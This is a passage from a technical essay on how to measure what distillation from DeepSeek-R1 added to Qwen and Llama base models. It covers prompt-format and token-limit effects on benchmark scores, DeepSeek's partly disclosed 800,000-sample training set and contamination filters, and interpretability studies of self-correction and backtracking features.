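The parent's score is uncertain even on an uncontaminated test, because a base model's performance depends heavily on the prompt format. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the two maths-specialised parents the same problems in four formats. The "R1 template" describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. The "Qwen template" is Qwen's own chat format with an instruction to reason step by step. The table subtracts each parent's MATH-500 score from the distilled model's score, which Hochlehnert and colleagues measured as 84.9 at 1.5B and 94.1 at 7B.

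| Prompt for the parent | 1.5B parent | Gain at 1.5B | 7B parent | Gain at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | +63.7 | 0.0 | +94.1 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | +51.9 | 50.6 | +43.5 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | +34.5 | 61.6 | +32.5 |
| Question alone | 61.8 | +23.1 | 69.0 | +25.1 |

The first row is an extreme case, but it would be an easy mistake to make, since a researcher might reasonably choose the R1 template to treat both models alike. At 7B this would credit distillation with the whole of the distilled model's score, including everything the parent could already do. (The published AIME 2024 score for the 7B parent with the question alone, 0.2 per cent, looks like a misprint for 20.0, because the average over the five benchmarks only works with the higher figure.)

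Liu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models do best with the bare question because Qwen pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to answer a question, instead of continuing the text, when the researchers used the R1 template. Giving every parent the same prompt therefore favours one family over the other, and could create a false difference between the Qwen 7B and Llama 8B pairs.

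Memorization of the benchmarks could also explain part of why the bare question gives higher scores, since a bare question is the format closest to a web page. The results on MinervaMath suggest that this is not the main reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce almost none of that benchmark, but removing the Qwen template still raised its score from 9.9 to 21.3 per cent. The proportional increase is larger than on MATH-500, much of which the model can reproduce.

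Prompt effects can also upset the three-way comparison of a general base, a maths-specialised base and a distilled model. On MATH-500, Hochlehnert and colleagues report these scores:

| Size | General Qwen2.5 base | Maths-specialised base | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.3 | 51.7 | 84.9 |
| 7B | 64.6 | 64.3 | 94.1 |

A trillion tokens of mathematics appear to add 48 points at 1.5B and nothing at 7B, probably because the general 1.5B model mostly failed to answer in a usable form. Its instruct version scores 57.5, which supports this explanation. The maths-specialised 1.5B model's score of 51.7 may also be too low, since Liu and colleagues obtained a score 10 points higher using the question alone as the prompt.

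Low baselines seem to be common in research on reasoning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a re-examination of seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with better reasoning. The gains disappeared because the papers had reported much lower scores for the starting models than earlier work had. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, with a larger k for the trained model than for the base model. Some of the measured improvement then comes from the extra tries. Both works are about reinforcement learning, but the same mistakes would inflate the apparent effect of distillation.

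### Token limits and sampling

The distilled models do worse than their parents when the token limit is tight. Liu and colleagues limited the parents to 3,000 tokens per answer because those models have a 4,000-token context, and ran the distilled models at both 3,000 and 8,000 tokens.

| Average score on five benchmarks | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, question alone, 3,000 tokens | 33.1 | 38.2 |
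| Distilled model, 3,000 tokens | 22.0 | 28.5 |
| Distilled model, 8,000 tokens | 41.5 | 54.7 |

At 7B, the gain is −9.7 points when both models have the same 3,000-token limit and +16.5 with the longer limit. The first figure fairly measures what a user gets from that fixed budget, but not which problems the distilled model can solve. Hochlehnert and colleagues instead gave each model a limit that suited its training, 4,096 tokens for the parents and 32,768 for the distilled models, so the gains they report include the benefit of writing up to eight times as much.

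Random sampling matters most on the small contests. In the same study, scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, moved them by up to 15 points. The distilled 7B model's AIME 2024 score also varied by up to 6 points across five computing clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds on contests of this size and choosing sampling settings separately for each model. Separate settings are particularly important for base-versus-distill comparisons because DeepSeek publishes settings that suit its distilled models, and there is no reason to expect them to suit the base models.

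### Reading the answer

A grading program can also misread a correct answer, and it may do so more often for one model than for the other. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which a base model answers a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explains why C is wrong. Most graders would score only the letter. The paper argues that this is a mistake because base models are trained to produce plausible text, which can include a wrong answer followed by a correction.

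The resulting error can be as large as a real gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a grader that took the last option mentioned anywhere in a response as the model's answer. This penalized models that gave the right answer and then discussed the other options, but not models that answered briefly. On one test, it gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. In a comparison between a distilled model and its parent, the error could favor either one, depending on which writes more after its answer.

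Balunovic and colleagues guard against such errors by having a second language model grade every answer and by inspecting each disagreement themselves. They also look for suspiciously short responses and for correct answers that appear in the reasoning but not in the final box. These checks matter most when the parent is a base model.

### Why no prompt suits both models equally

DeepSeek's changes to the tokenizers make it difficult to give a distilled model and its parent the same input. The problem is the special tokens, which mark things such as the start of a user's turn or the end of a reply. The model uses each token's ID number to look up a vector. DeepSeek's fine-tuning taught the distilled models what its special tokens mean, but the parents never had that training.

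A prompt in DeepSeek's chat format can go wrong in two ways with a parent model. If the parent's tokenizer does not recognise a control token, it splits the token into ordinary characters. If the researcher uses the distilled model's tokenizer for both models, the token IDs match, but an ID may point to an embedding that was barely trained in the parent or was trained for another use. Comparing the two tokenizers' IDs for the same prompt reveals only the first problem.

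Omitting the control tokens solves the technical problem but puts the distilled model at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that chat-trained models generally scored lower without a template, and best with their own template and a math instruction. Using the bare question, which suits a Qwen base model, is therefore the wrong choice for the model distilled from it.

A fairer approach is to try several formats on each model and compare the best results:

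max_f Y(D, f) − max_f Y(P, f),

where f is the prompt format. The researcher should choose the formats on a separate set of problems, since picking the highest score on the test itself would favour whichever model had more formats to choose from. For the 7B pair on MATH-500, the 94.1 per cent that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the distilled model and the 72.2 that Wu and colleagues measured for the parent with no template give a gain of about 22 points. Removing the template also makes it easier for the parent to use what it memorised, so the gain on unseen problems of the same difficulty could be larger.

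## The unpublished 800,000 training samples

DeepSeek has described in some detail the samples used to train the six distilled models but has not published the full set. More than 90% of the text is mathematics and programming, and an unfinished version of R1 generated the reasoning in it. So nobody outside the company can search the full set for benchmark problems or trace a distilled model's behavior to the examples that produced it.

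### What the set contains

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* divides the set into five domains and gives the average sample length in each. Multiplying the number of samples by the average length gives the amount of text.

| Domain | Samples | Share of samples, % | Average tokens | Total tokens, millions | Share of tokens, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1 | 6,094 | 2,409 | 55.9 |
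| Programming | 211,129 | 26.2 | 7,436 | 1,570 | 36.4 |
| Science and technical subjects (STEM) | 10,124 | 1.3 | 4,929 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3 | 2,739 | 28 | 0.7 |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1 | 1,420 | 252 | 5.9 |
| All | 804,745 | 100 | 5,355 | 4,310 | 100 |

The general samples, which include creative writing, role-play and open-ended questions, make up 22 per cent of the set by number but only 6 per cent by length. Which figure better reflects their influence depends on how DeepSeek averaged the training loss. If sample i has nᵢ tokens and a total loss of Lᵢ, the two usual choices over N samples are

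Σᵢ Lᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ and (1/N) Σᵢ (Lᵢ / nᵢ).

The general data gets about 6 per cent of the weight under the left-hand formula, which counts every token equally, and 22 per cent under the right-hand one, which counts every sample equally. DeepSeek does not say which it used. With either formula, an average update of 64 samples included about 14 general ones, so it would be a mistake to treat a distilled model's conversational behaviour as a side effect of learning mathematics.

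The dataset contains so few science samples that they probably taught the models little new science. If a distilled model beats its parent on GPQA Diamond, a more likely explanation is that it reasons at greater length about facts it learned before distillation.

Almost all the samples are single exchanges, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1's ability to hold longer conversations. The same would apply to the distilled models. This matters most at 70B, where the parent was already a chat model. If the distilled 70B model handles long conversations worse than its parent, the cause may be the shortage of such conversations in the data rather than the reasoning.

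The table doesn't quite match DeepSeek's description of about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, because its four reasoning domains add up to 626,933. Rounding may explain the difference, or DeepSeek may have counted some software engineering samples, such as program repair and web development, as non-reasoning data in the text and as programming in the table. If so, some programming samples may not have gone through the checks that DeepSeek describes for reasoning data.

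### How DeepSeek made the samples

DeepSeek produced the reasoning samples by rejection sampling. It collected questions with known answers, had a partly trained R1 write several responses to each, and kept only the good responses. Where a fixed rule could check the result, for instance by comparing a number with the reference answer, DeepSeek used the rule. For some other questions, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked whether the response was correct.

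The published example of the judging prompt instructs V3 to accept a response only if it agrees with the reference "in both reasoning process and final conclusion", so V3 may have rejected sound but unusual solutions. DeepSeek does not report how many samples V3 judged or how often it was wrong.

DeepSeek then removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because it was hard to read. If π(y | x) is the probability that the partly trained R1 writes response y to question x, the distilled models learned from something closer to

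q(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · c(x, y) · s(y),

where c is 1 for a response judged correct and s is 1 for one that passes the readability filter, and both are otherwise 0. A habit in a distilled model can therefore come from the way the teacher writes (π) or from what DeepSeek chose to keep (c and s).

For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 responses before distillation. If the distilled 7B model writes less, a researcher might conclude that long reasoning replaces code, when in fact the filter had removed many training examples with code in their reasoning. It is unclear how many the filter removed, but it cannot have removed all code, because DeepSeek's published programming sample has short function definitions in its reasoning.

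DeepSeek took some of the general samples from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. For certain tasks, it prompted V3 to write reasoning before the answer, but simple messages such as "hello" got none. DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considers what the user needs, and human annotators checked the results. In the published example, a request for a short poem, the reasoning restates the task and then plans a theme and a rhyme scheme.

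DeepSeek also shaped the voice of the mathematical reasoning. R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning alone, tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek thought users would prefer "I", so annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, and a language model produced more from those examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on this material before any reinforcement learning, and it cautions that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". If a study finds a chatty first-person voice in a distilled model but not in its parent, the difference may come from DeepSeek's decision about what users would like.

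### What "distilled from R1" means

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two accounts of where the samples came from. The appendix on distillation describes all 800,000 as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", while the appendix on training data traces the reasoning samples to a checkpoint from the end of the first stage of reinforcement learning. The second account must be closer to the truth, because DeepSeek produced the finished R1 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same 800,000 samples and then running a second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could have used the finished R1 to rewrite the answers for the smaller models, but it says it distilled them on the data described in the training-data appendix.

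DeepSeek's scores for its intermediate models indicate how much the difference matters. R1-Dev2 appears to be the checkpoint that generated the reasoning samples, and R1-Dev3 is V3-Base after fine-tuning on the full set. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers a response to a reference response.

| Benchmark | R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev3 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
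| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

"Distilled from R1" is a reasonable shorthand for mathematics and science, where the checkpoint was nearly as good as the finished model, but it is misleading for conversation. Most of R1's advantage on AlpacaEval came from the second stage of reinforcement learning, after DeepSeek had collected the samples. DeepSeek also added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. If a distilled model refuses fewer harmful requests than R1, the reason could be its smaller size, but it could also be that its training data predates R1's safety rewards.

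R1-Dev3 is in effect a seventh distilled model, made from a much larger parent, V3-Base. For this one, DeepSeek also reports some of the parent's scores. R1-Dev3 scores higher than V3-Base on IFEval (78.1 versus 58.6) and on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning (83.1 versus 64.4), but lower on C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark (86.4 versus 90.1). Training on the set can therefore lower some scores while raising others, at least in a 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek does not list R1-Dev3 among its released models, so nobody else can examine it.

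Some of the general samples came from V3 rather than R1. V3's pretraining data is undisclosed, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all* reports that DeepSeek acknowledges the data may include text from OpenAI's or other companies' models. Some of the teacher's habits could therefore have originated in those models, before DeepSeek's own training.

### DeepSeek's search for benchmark problems

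To keep test problems out of its data, DeepSeek removed text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a benchmark question or its reference solution. For its mathematical fine-tuning data, it also used only problems from competitions held before 2023.

The date limit is the stronger protection for recent contests. If DeepSeek applied it consistently, the mathematics samples contain no AIME 2024 or AIME 2025 problems, so the distilled models' gains on those contests did not come from training on the questions. Consistent with this, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the two smallest models gained about equally on the two contests.

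The same limit does not prevent overlap with MATH-500, whose problems come from older competitions. DeepSeek drew on contests from the same period, which probably made overlap more likely and left the ten-word filter to catch it. Its published mathematics sample is a problem from the 1991 AIME, so the distilled models were trained on past AIME problems, which may have made them familiar with the contest's style.

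A ten-word filter misses reworded problems. Suppose a benchmark includes the problem "Find the number of positive integers less than 1000 that are divisible by 7." The training problem "How many multiples of 7 are there among the positive integers below 1000?" has the same answer but shares no run of ten words with it. The filter would also miss translations, which matters because DeepSeek's mathematics data is mainly in Chinese and English. DeepSeek acknowledges that its method cannot catch paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated.

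The assurances for programming are weaker because DeepSeek gives no date limit for that part of the fine-tuning data. It collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder for an earlier stage of R1's training. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from those two contest sites and LeetCode. DeepSeek tested its models on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, so most training problems were probably older, but DeepSeek does not confirm this.

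The filter also covered V3-Base's pretraining data, where it removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. This had no effect on the Qwen and Llama parents, which other companies pretrained. It protects the teacher only partially, because V3-Base's data runs to July 2024, several months after AIME 2024, and only the ten-word filter was there to keep out web pages discussing that contest.

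### What the missing details prevent

| Not disclosed | What outsiders cannot do |
|---|---|
| The questions | Search for reworded or translated benchmark problems |
| The responses | Trace a distilled model's behaviour to particular examples |
| How many responses DeepSeek rejected, and why | Separate the teacher's habits from the effects of selection |
| How many responses it kept per question | Tell how varied the problems were |
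| Whether it selected questions by difficulty | Explain why gains differ between easy and hard problems |
| The thresholds for long paragraphs and mixed languages | Reproduce the filter on other data |
| Which general samples concern safety or the model's identity | Explain refusals, or what a model calls itself |

The sample totals don't show how many different questions the set contains. The 395,285 mathematics samples could be one solution each to 395,285 problems, or many solutions each to far fewer. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data has about 26,000 mathematics questions. If all the samples came from those, each question would have about 15 solutions, and a distilled model would have trained on solutions to the same question 30 to 46 times over two to three epochs. DeepSeek says it expanded the pool of questions for this stage, but not by how much.

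Rejection sampling can also skew the data towards easy questions. If the teacher answers a question k times and is right with probability p, it produces kp correct responses on average, and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 16 attempts, a question the teacher gets right 90 per cent of the time yields an average of 14.4 correct responses, and one it gets right 5 per cent of the time yields 0.8. If DeepSeek kept every correct response, the easy question would appear 18 times as often. If it kept at most one per question, the hard question would still be missing 44 per cent of the time, but the imbalance would be much smaller. This matters for interpreting the finding by Zhao and colleagues that reasoning models gained most on hard questions, because the number of hard questions in the models' training data is unknown.

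DeepSeek's cost figures put a loose limit on how much it rejected. It spent about 5,000 GPU-hours creating its fine-tuning data, and the four reasoning domains contain 4.06 billion tokens, or 225 tokens kept per GPU per second. DeepSeek does not give the actual generation speed, but if each GPU could generate 1,000 tokens a second, for example, DeepSeek kept at least 23 per cent of what it generated.

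The filter for mixed languages shows why the rejected responses matter. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model it calls DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and found that the model increasingly mixed languages unless it was rewarded for consistency. The tendency could come from the Qwen parent, from mixed-language samples that got past the filter, or from the reinforcement learning itself. A researcher with access to the samples could at least check the second possibility.

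Safety and identity are even harder to study. DeepSeek lists "self-cognition", meaning questions about the model itself, among the non-reasoning data, but gives no count. It does not mention safety as a category of the 800k set. If a distilled model refuses a request that its parent answers, the cause could be a few hundred explicit refusals among the general samples or a broader effect of learning to act as an assistant. These explanations have different implications for how easily further training would remove the refusals.

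### What DeepSeek has released

The expanded paper announces the release of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data but has "xxx" in place of the address. It adds that DeepSeek uploaded the data as an attachment for the review process, so the reviewers may have seen samples that readers cannot see. The supplementary information for the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), instead links to a "data sample" on GitHub. Neither document gives a location for the full set.

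Peer review seems to have improved the disclosure. According to a summary on the research community site cdmHUB, reviewers pressed DeepSeek for more detail about how it handled contamination. Critics still found the disclosure inadequate. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* introduces a commentary that faults the study for "opaque training data disclosure" and poor reproducibility. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of 0 on disclosure of what data from its own products it uses in training, so it is unclear whether users' conversations contributed to the general samples.

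Fuller release is possible. Prime Intellect (2025), for example, published two million raw responses from R1, including those its checks had marked wrong.

DeepSeek has nevertheless disclosed much more than it had in January 2025, when it gave little beyond the two round totals and an outline of the filtering. DeepSeek says it trained all six models on the same data, so differences between them must come from their parents, sizes and training settings, including whether each was trained for two epochs or three. Publishing just the questions would settle much of the remaining uncertainty about contamination, because outsiders could compare them with every benchmark in both languages.

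## What studies of the models' internals can attribute to distillation

Distillation gave both the Qwen and Llama models internal features that make them write "wait" and reconsider. These features are harder to attribute to reasoning alone, because the same training run taught the models a chat format, which helps to trigger the hesitation in at least the 7B model. The Llama-3.1-8B pair is probably the best of the six for studying this, since its parent had neither concentrated mathematical pretraining nor instruction tuning. Some researchers argue that the parents could already reason. The evidence for this is stronger for the larger Qwen parents than for Llama, but it includes only one Llama pair.

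### How a crosscoder compares two models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark compared the distilled Qwen models at 1.5B, 7B and 14B with base models of the same sizes. They ran each pair of models on the same text and recorded each model's internal vector for every token, halfway through its layers. They then trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features to reconstruct both vectors.

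For each token, the crosscoder calculates how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(E_P a_P + E_D a_D + b),

where a_P and a_D are the vectors from the parent and the distilled model, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices E_P and E_D and the vector b. Each feature k also has one output vector per model, w_P and w_D. To rebuild a model's activity, the crosscoder multiplies each feature's output vector for that model by the feature's activity f_k and adds up the results. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty,

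Σₖ f_k (‖w_P‖ + ‖w_D‖),

where ‖w‖ is the length of a vector. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token. It also makes it costly for a feature to keep a long vector in a model where it has no use, so a pattern that occurs only in the distilled model should end up with a w_P close to zero.

The relative-norm score measures this:

s = ‖w_D‖ / (‖w_P‖ + ‖w_D‖).

A score of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means the feature is specific to the distilled model. A feature whose vector is three times as long in the distilled model as in the base model scores 0.75.

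A high score means that a feature is stronger in one model, but rarely that the other model lacks it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that ordinary crosscoders favour shared features because one shared feature reduces the error for both models. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, the 500 features most skewed towards Llama had an average score of only 0.89. A distilled model with larger activity overall would also score higher on every feature, because its output vectors have to be longer. Baek and Tegmark do not describe rescaling the two models' activity to the same size.

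### Self-correction features in the Qwen models

Baek and Tegmark found that the models in each pair shared most features. They had GPT-4o-mini label the 100 features at each end of the scale, base and distilled. Features at the distilled end included one for self-correction, often involving the word "wait", and one for checking calculations. Some features at the base end also responded to reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark think these only detect the word "wait", because manipulating them did not make the base model correct itself more.

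To test whether the distilled-leaning features cause the behaviour, they then switched off features with a score above 0.5 that responded most often to words such as "wait", "therefore", "alternatively" and "but", and measured how much the models' preference for those words fell. It fell sharply in the distilled model and hardly changed in the base model. Part of this contrast is built into the test, because a feature with a score above 0.5 has by definition a shorter vector in the base model, so switching it off removes less from that model.

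Steering provides better evidence. Adding one feature's vector made the distilled model write a long deliberation about 5 − 1, while adding another's made it answer a number-sequence question more briefly. The long answer checks the result several times but at one point gives it as 1, so the feature makes the model write as if it were checking without making the checks reliable.

A self-correction feature of this kind could come from the reasoning samples, but it might also depend on the chat format. For example, the feature could represent text inside the thinking markers and make hesitation more likely there. Running the same passages with and without the markers would test this. Researchers could also add a third model that was trained on a chat format but not on R1's style of reasoning, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. If the feature appeared in that model too, ordinary chat training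 could explain it.

Qwen pretrained the parents of the 1.5B and 7B distilled models on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so the parents' activations may become disordered in longer passages. A crosscoder trained on such passages could then assign a feature to the distilled model only because the parent had stopped working properly. Baek and Tegmark do not state the length of their passages. Limiting them to 4,000 tokens would remove this explanation.

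They also do not name the exact base checkpoints. If they used the general Qwen2.5 models at 1.5B and 7B, some of the features attributed to distillation could come from Qwen's mathematical pretraining.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of training from the effect of extended thinking. It measures how much a model's internal activity varies, using versions of Qwen3-4B. The variation was greater in the reasoning-tuned model than in the base model even with thinking mode off, and it rose further with thinking mode on. The first increase cannot come from extended thinking, but it could come from chat training.

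Baek and Tegmark's results on size have a more serious confound. The average relative-norm score was clearly higher for the 14B pair than for the smaller pairs, and Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger distilled models may have more distilled-only features. But the 14B model also has a general parent, while the smaller models have maths-specialised ones. A general parent probably had more mathematics left to learn, which could add distilled-only features at any size. The learning rate is an unlikely explanation, because DeepSeek used a lower one for the 14B model than for the two smaller models.

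Baek and Tegmark's test of word analogies has the same problem. If a model represents the step from "man" to "woman" in the same way as the step from "king" to "queen", the vectors for the four words form a parallelogram. At 1.5B, the base model generally came closer to a parallelogram than the distilled model. At 14B, the distilled model came closer for every type of relation they tested. Baek and Tegmark conclude that distilled models become better organised with size, but the change could also reflect the different kinds of base model used at the two sizes.

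### Transcoder adapters and the 7B Qwen pair

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares the 7B distilled model with its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Transcoder adapters describe how the two models' computation differs, focusing on the feed-forward blocks, whereas a crosscoder describes what the models represent.

At each layer, the adapter T learns to satisfy

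F_P(x) + T(x) ≈ F_D(x),

where F_P and F_D are the feed-forward blocks of the parent and the distilled model, and x is their input. The researchers started with the distilled model, put the parent's feed-forward blocks in place of its own, and trained the adapters to make up the difference. Each of the 28 layers has 8,192 adapter features, or about 229,000 in all. In the version that Hu and colleagues studied most closely, an average of 1.4 features per layer were active on each token.

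The main control is a hybrid that combines the parent's feed-forward blocks with the rest of the distilled model, without an adapter. If the distilled model's other parts, such as attention, were enough to produce long reasoning, the hybrid would reason at length, but it wrote only about 1,200 tokens per answer and its accuracy was close to the parent's. This is also evidence that long-context training alone doesn't explain the long reasoning, because the hybrid kept the distilled model's attention heads, which handle token positions.

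Mismatched parts could have damaged the hybrid, whose text broke down into repetition in 32 per cent of responses, compared with 0.2 per cent for the distilled model. Hu and colleagues retrained the layers that rescale the hybrid's activity and tried adding worked examples to the prompt, but neither produced reasoning. The control therefore shows that the feed-forward changes are necessary in this model, though attention may also contribute.

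The table shows how often each version's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's, on text that the distilled model had written.

| Version | Different next token, % |
|---|---|
| Parent | 39.2 |
| Hybrid | 28.5 |
| Hybrid with adapters | 9.2 to 13.6 |
| Hybrid with retrained feed-forward blocks | 8.5 |

The adapters usually recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the distilled model's gain in accuracy over its parent. That range depends on the parent's score, which Hu and colleagues measured with worked examples in the prompt. Suppose the parent scores 60, the adapter version 84 and the distilled model 94. The adapter then recovers 24 of the 34 points, or 71 per cent. If a better prompt raised only the parent's score, to 70, that share would fall to 58 per cent.

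Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a sample of 7,000 adapter features. It labelled about 48 per cent as general language, 37 per cent as subject matter such as mathematics or code, and 8.6 per cent as reasoning. The researchers therefore suggest that more of the training's effect may come from subject knowledge than from mechanisms specific to reasoning.

The 8.6 per cent figure uses a narrow definition of reasoning. The instructions to GPT-5-mini limit the label to habits typical of reasoning models, such as hesitation, self-correction and thinking out loud, and class words like "therefore" as general language and phrases like "let x be" as mathematics. A feature that helps the model take a correct step in a proof could thus count as language or mathematics. A feature that responds to mathematical text also does not necessarily contain new mathematical knowledge. As Hu and colleagues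 point out, the text shows where the computation changed, and the parent may already have had the underlying representation.

A group's share of the features is also a poor guide to its importance. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation to 5,623 features, only 2.4 per cent of the total. Most of these directly promote words such as "wait" and "hmm". The other 811 are template features, which respond mainly at fixed points in the chat format, such as the start of the assistant's turn. The researchers removed these groups from the full adapter and added them to the hybrid.

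| Version | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without the hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with template features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation-word features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

The combined effect of the two groups was almost five times the sum of their separate effects. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than changing these 5,623, so the result does not come from disturbing the model in general. This interaction means that reasoning and chat format are not fully separable explanations for this pair. The model's hesitation depends partly on the format, which marks its output as a reply to a user.

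Removing both groups cut the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy did not fall on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond or a set of 40 AMC problems, but it dropped from 26 to 20 per cent on AIME 2025, a difference of about two problems. Much of the hesitation therefore seems unnecessary for accuracy, at least on easier problems.

One example also suggests that "wait" often does not mark a detected error. After about 1,100 tokens of work on an AIME problem, the model reached the correct answer, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". When Hu and colleagues traced the causes of that prediction, they found no meaningful influence from the number 70 and no adapter features that checked it. They saw similar patterns elsewhere. The tracing covers only what distillation added to the feed-forward blocks, so the parent model's computation could still have contributed.

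### Why the Llama-3.1-8B pair is useful

The parent in the Llama 8B pair had neither specialised mathematical pretraining nor earlier instruction tuning, and it reproduces few benchmark problems. The 14B and 32B Qwen parents are also general base models, but they were trained on Qwen's specialised mathematics data and may have memorised more of the benchmarks.

Long text is also less of a concern, because Meta reports a context length of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1. The main remaining confound is the chat and assistant training that accompanied the reasoning training.

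*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) applies crosscoders to several layers of this pair and identifies a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Changing their activity led to different kinds of reasoning, including starting again, recalling earlier knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. These features appear in a model with a general Llama parent, so "wait" features in the Qwen models are unlikely to be just a by-product of specialised mathematical pretraining. The Llama result does not rule out the chat format as a cause.

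Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used the same pair to ask where backtracking comes from. They had the distilled model answer 300 prompts and GPT-4o mark the sentences in which it abandoned one line of reasoning for another. They then ran both models on this text and calculated, separately for each,

v = (average activity shortly before backtracking) − (average activity overall).

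The vector v is a direction in the model's internal activity. It worked best when taken from layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Adding the parent's version of v to the distilled model increased backtracking about as effectively as adding the distilled model's own version, but neither version made the parent backtrack.

The two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so they overlap substantially but are not the same. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed something the parent already represented.

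Ward and colleagues' controls support a link between the vector and backtracking. The vector had a much larger effect than random noise, the model's average activity, or similar vectors for deduction and setting up a problem. It also did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait" directly. However, noise had some effect, and the direction was often active when no backtracking followed, so they describe the direction as one part of a larger mechanism.

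The measurement is also approximate, because it counts the words "wait" and "hmm" as signs of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63 per cent of the sentences containing these keywords as backtracking without steering, and 48 per cent at the strongest steering checked. The researchers' own reading put the figure at about 83 per cent. Some of the measured increase could therefore be hesitation without a real change of approach.

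A more basic limitation is that the parent model, Llama, was reading text written by the distilled model. Llama's activations before the text changes direction might represent uncertainty or a sentence that is going badly, and a model could learn to represent either from ordinary writing. That would support the claim that distillation reused an existing representation, but not the claim that Llama could already backtrack.

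### Whether the parents could already reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by trying to make the parents reason without retraining them. They first sorted sentences from a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as calculating or restating the problem. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the parent towards the reasoning model's next token.

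The parent then solved new problems with help from these vectors. Whenever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, the reasoning model's activity determined which category to use, and the researchers added the corresponding vector to the parent. They measured the recovery, which is the share of the accuracy gap that this steering closed:

recovery = (steered parent − parent) / (reasoning model − parent).

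The study covered four distilled models, four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models and Qwen's QwQ-32B. Other developers trained the ORZ models with reinforcement learning directly from base models, while QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The last column averages the recovery on GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 problems from MATH.

| Parent | Reasoning model | MATH-500, parent to reasoning model | Average recovery, % |
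|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled 1.5B | 66.5 to 93.4 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled 8B | 32.3 to 94.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled 14B | 63.4 to 97.0 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled 32B | 61.0 to 97.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9 to 98.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 to 36.6 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 to 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9 to 87.6 | 62.2 |
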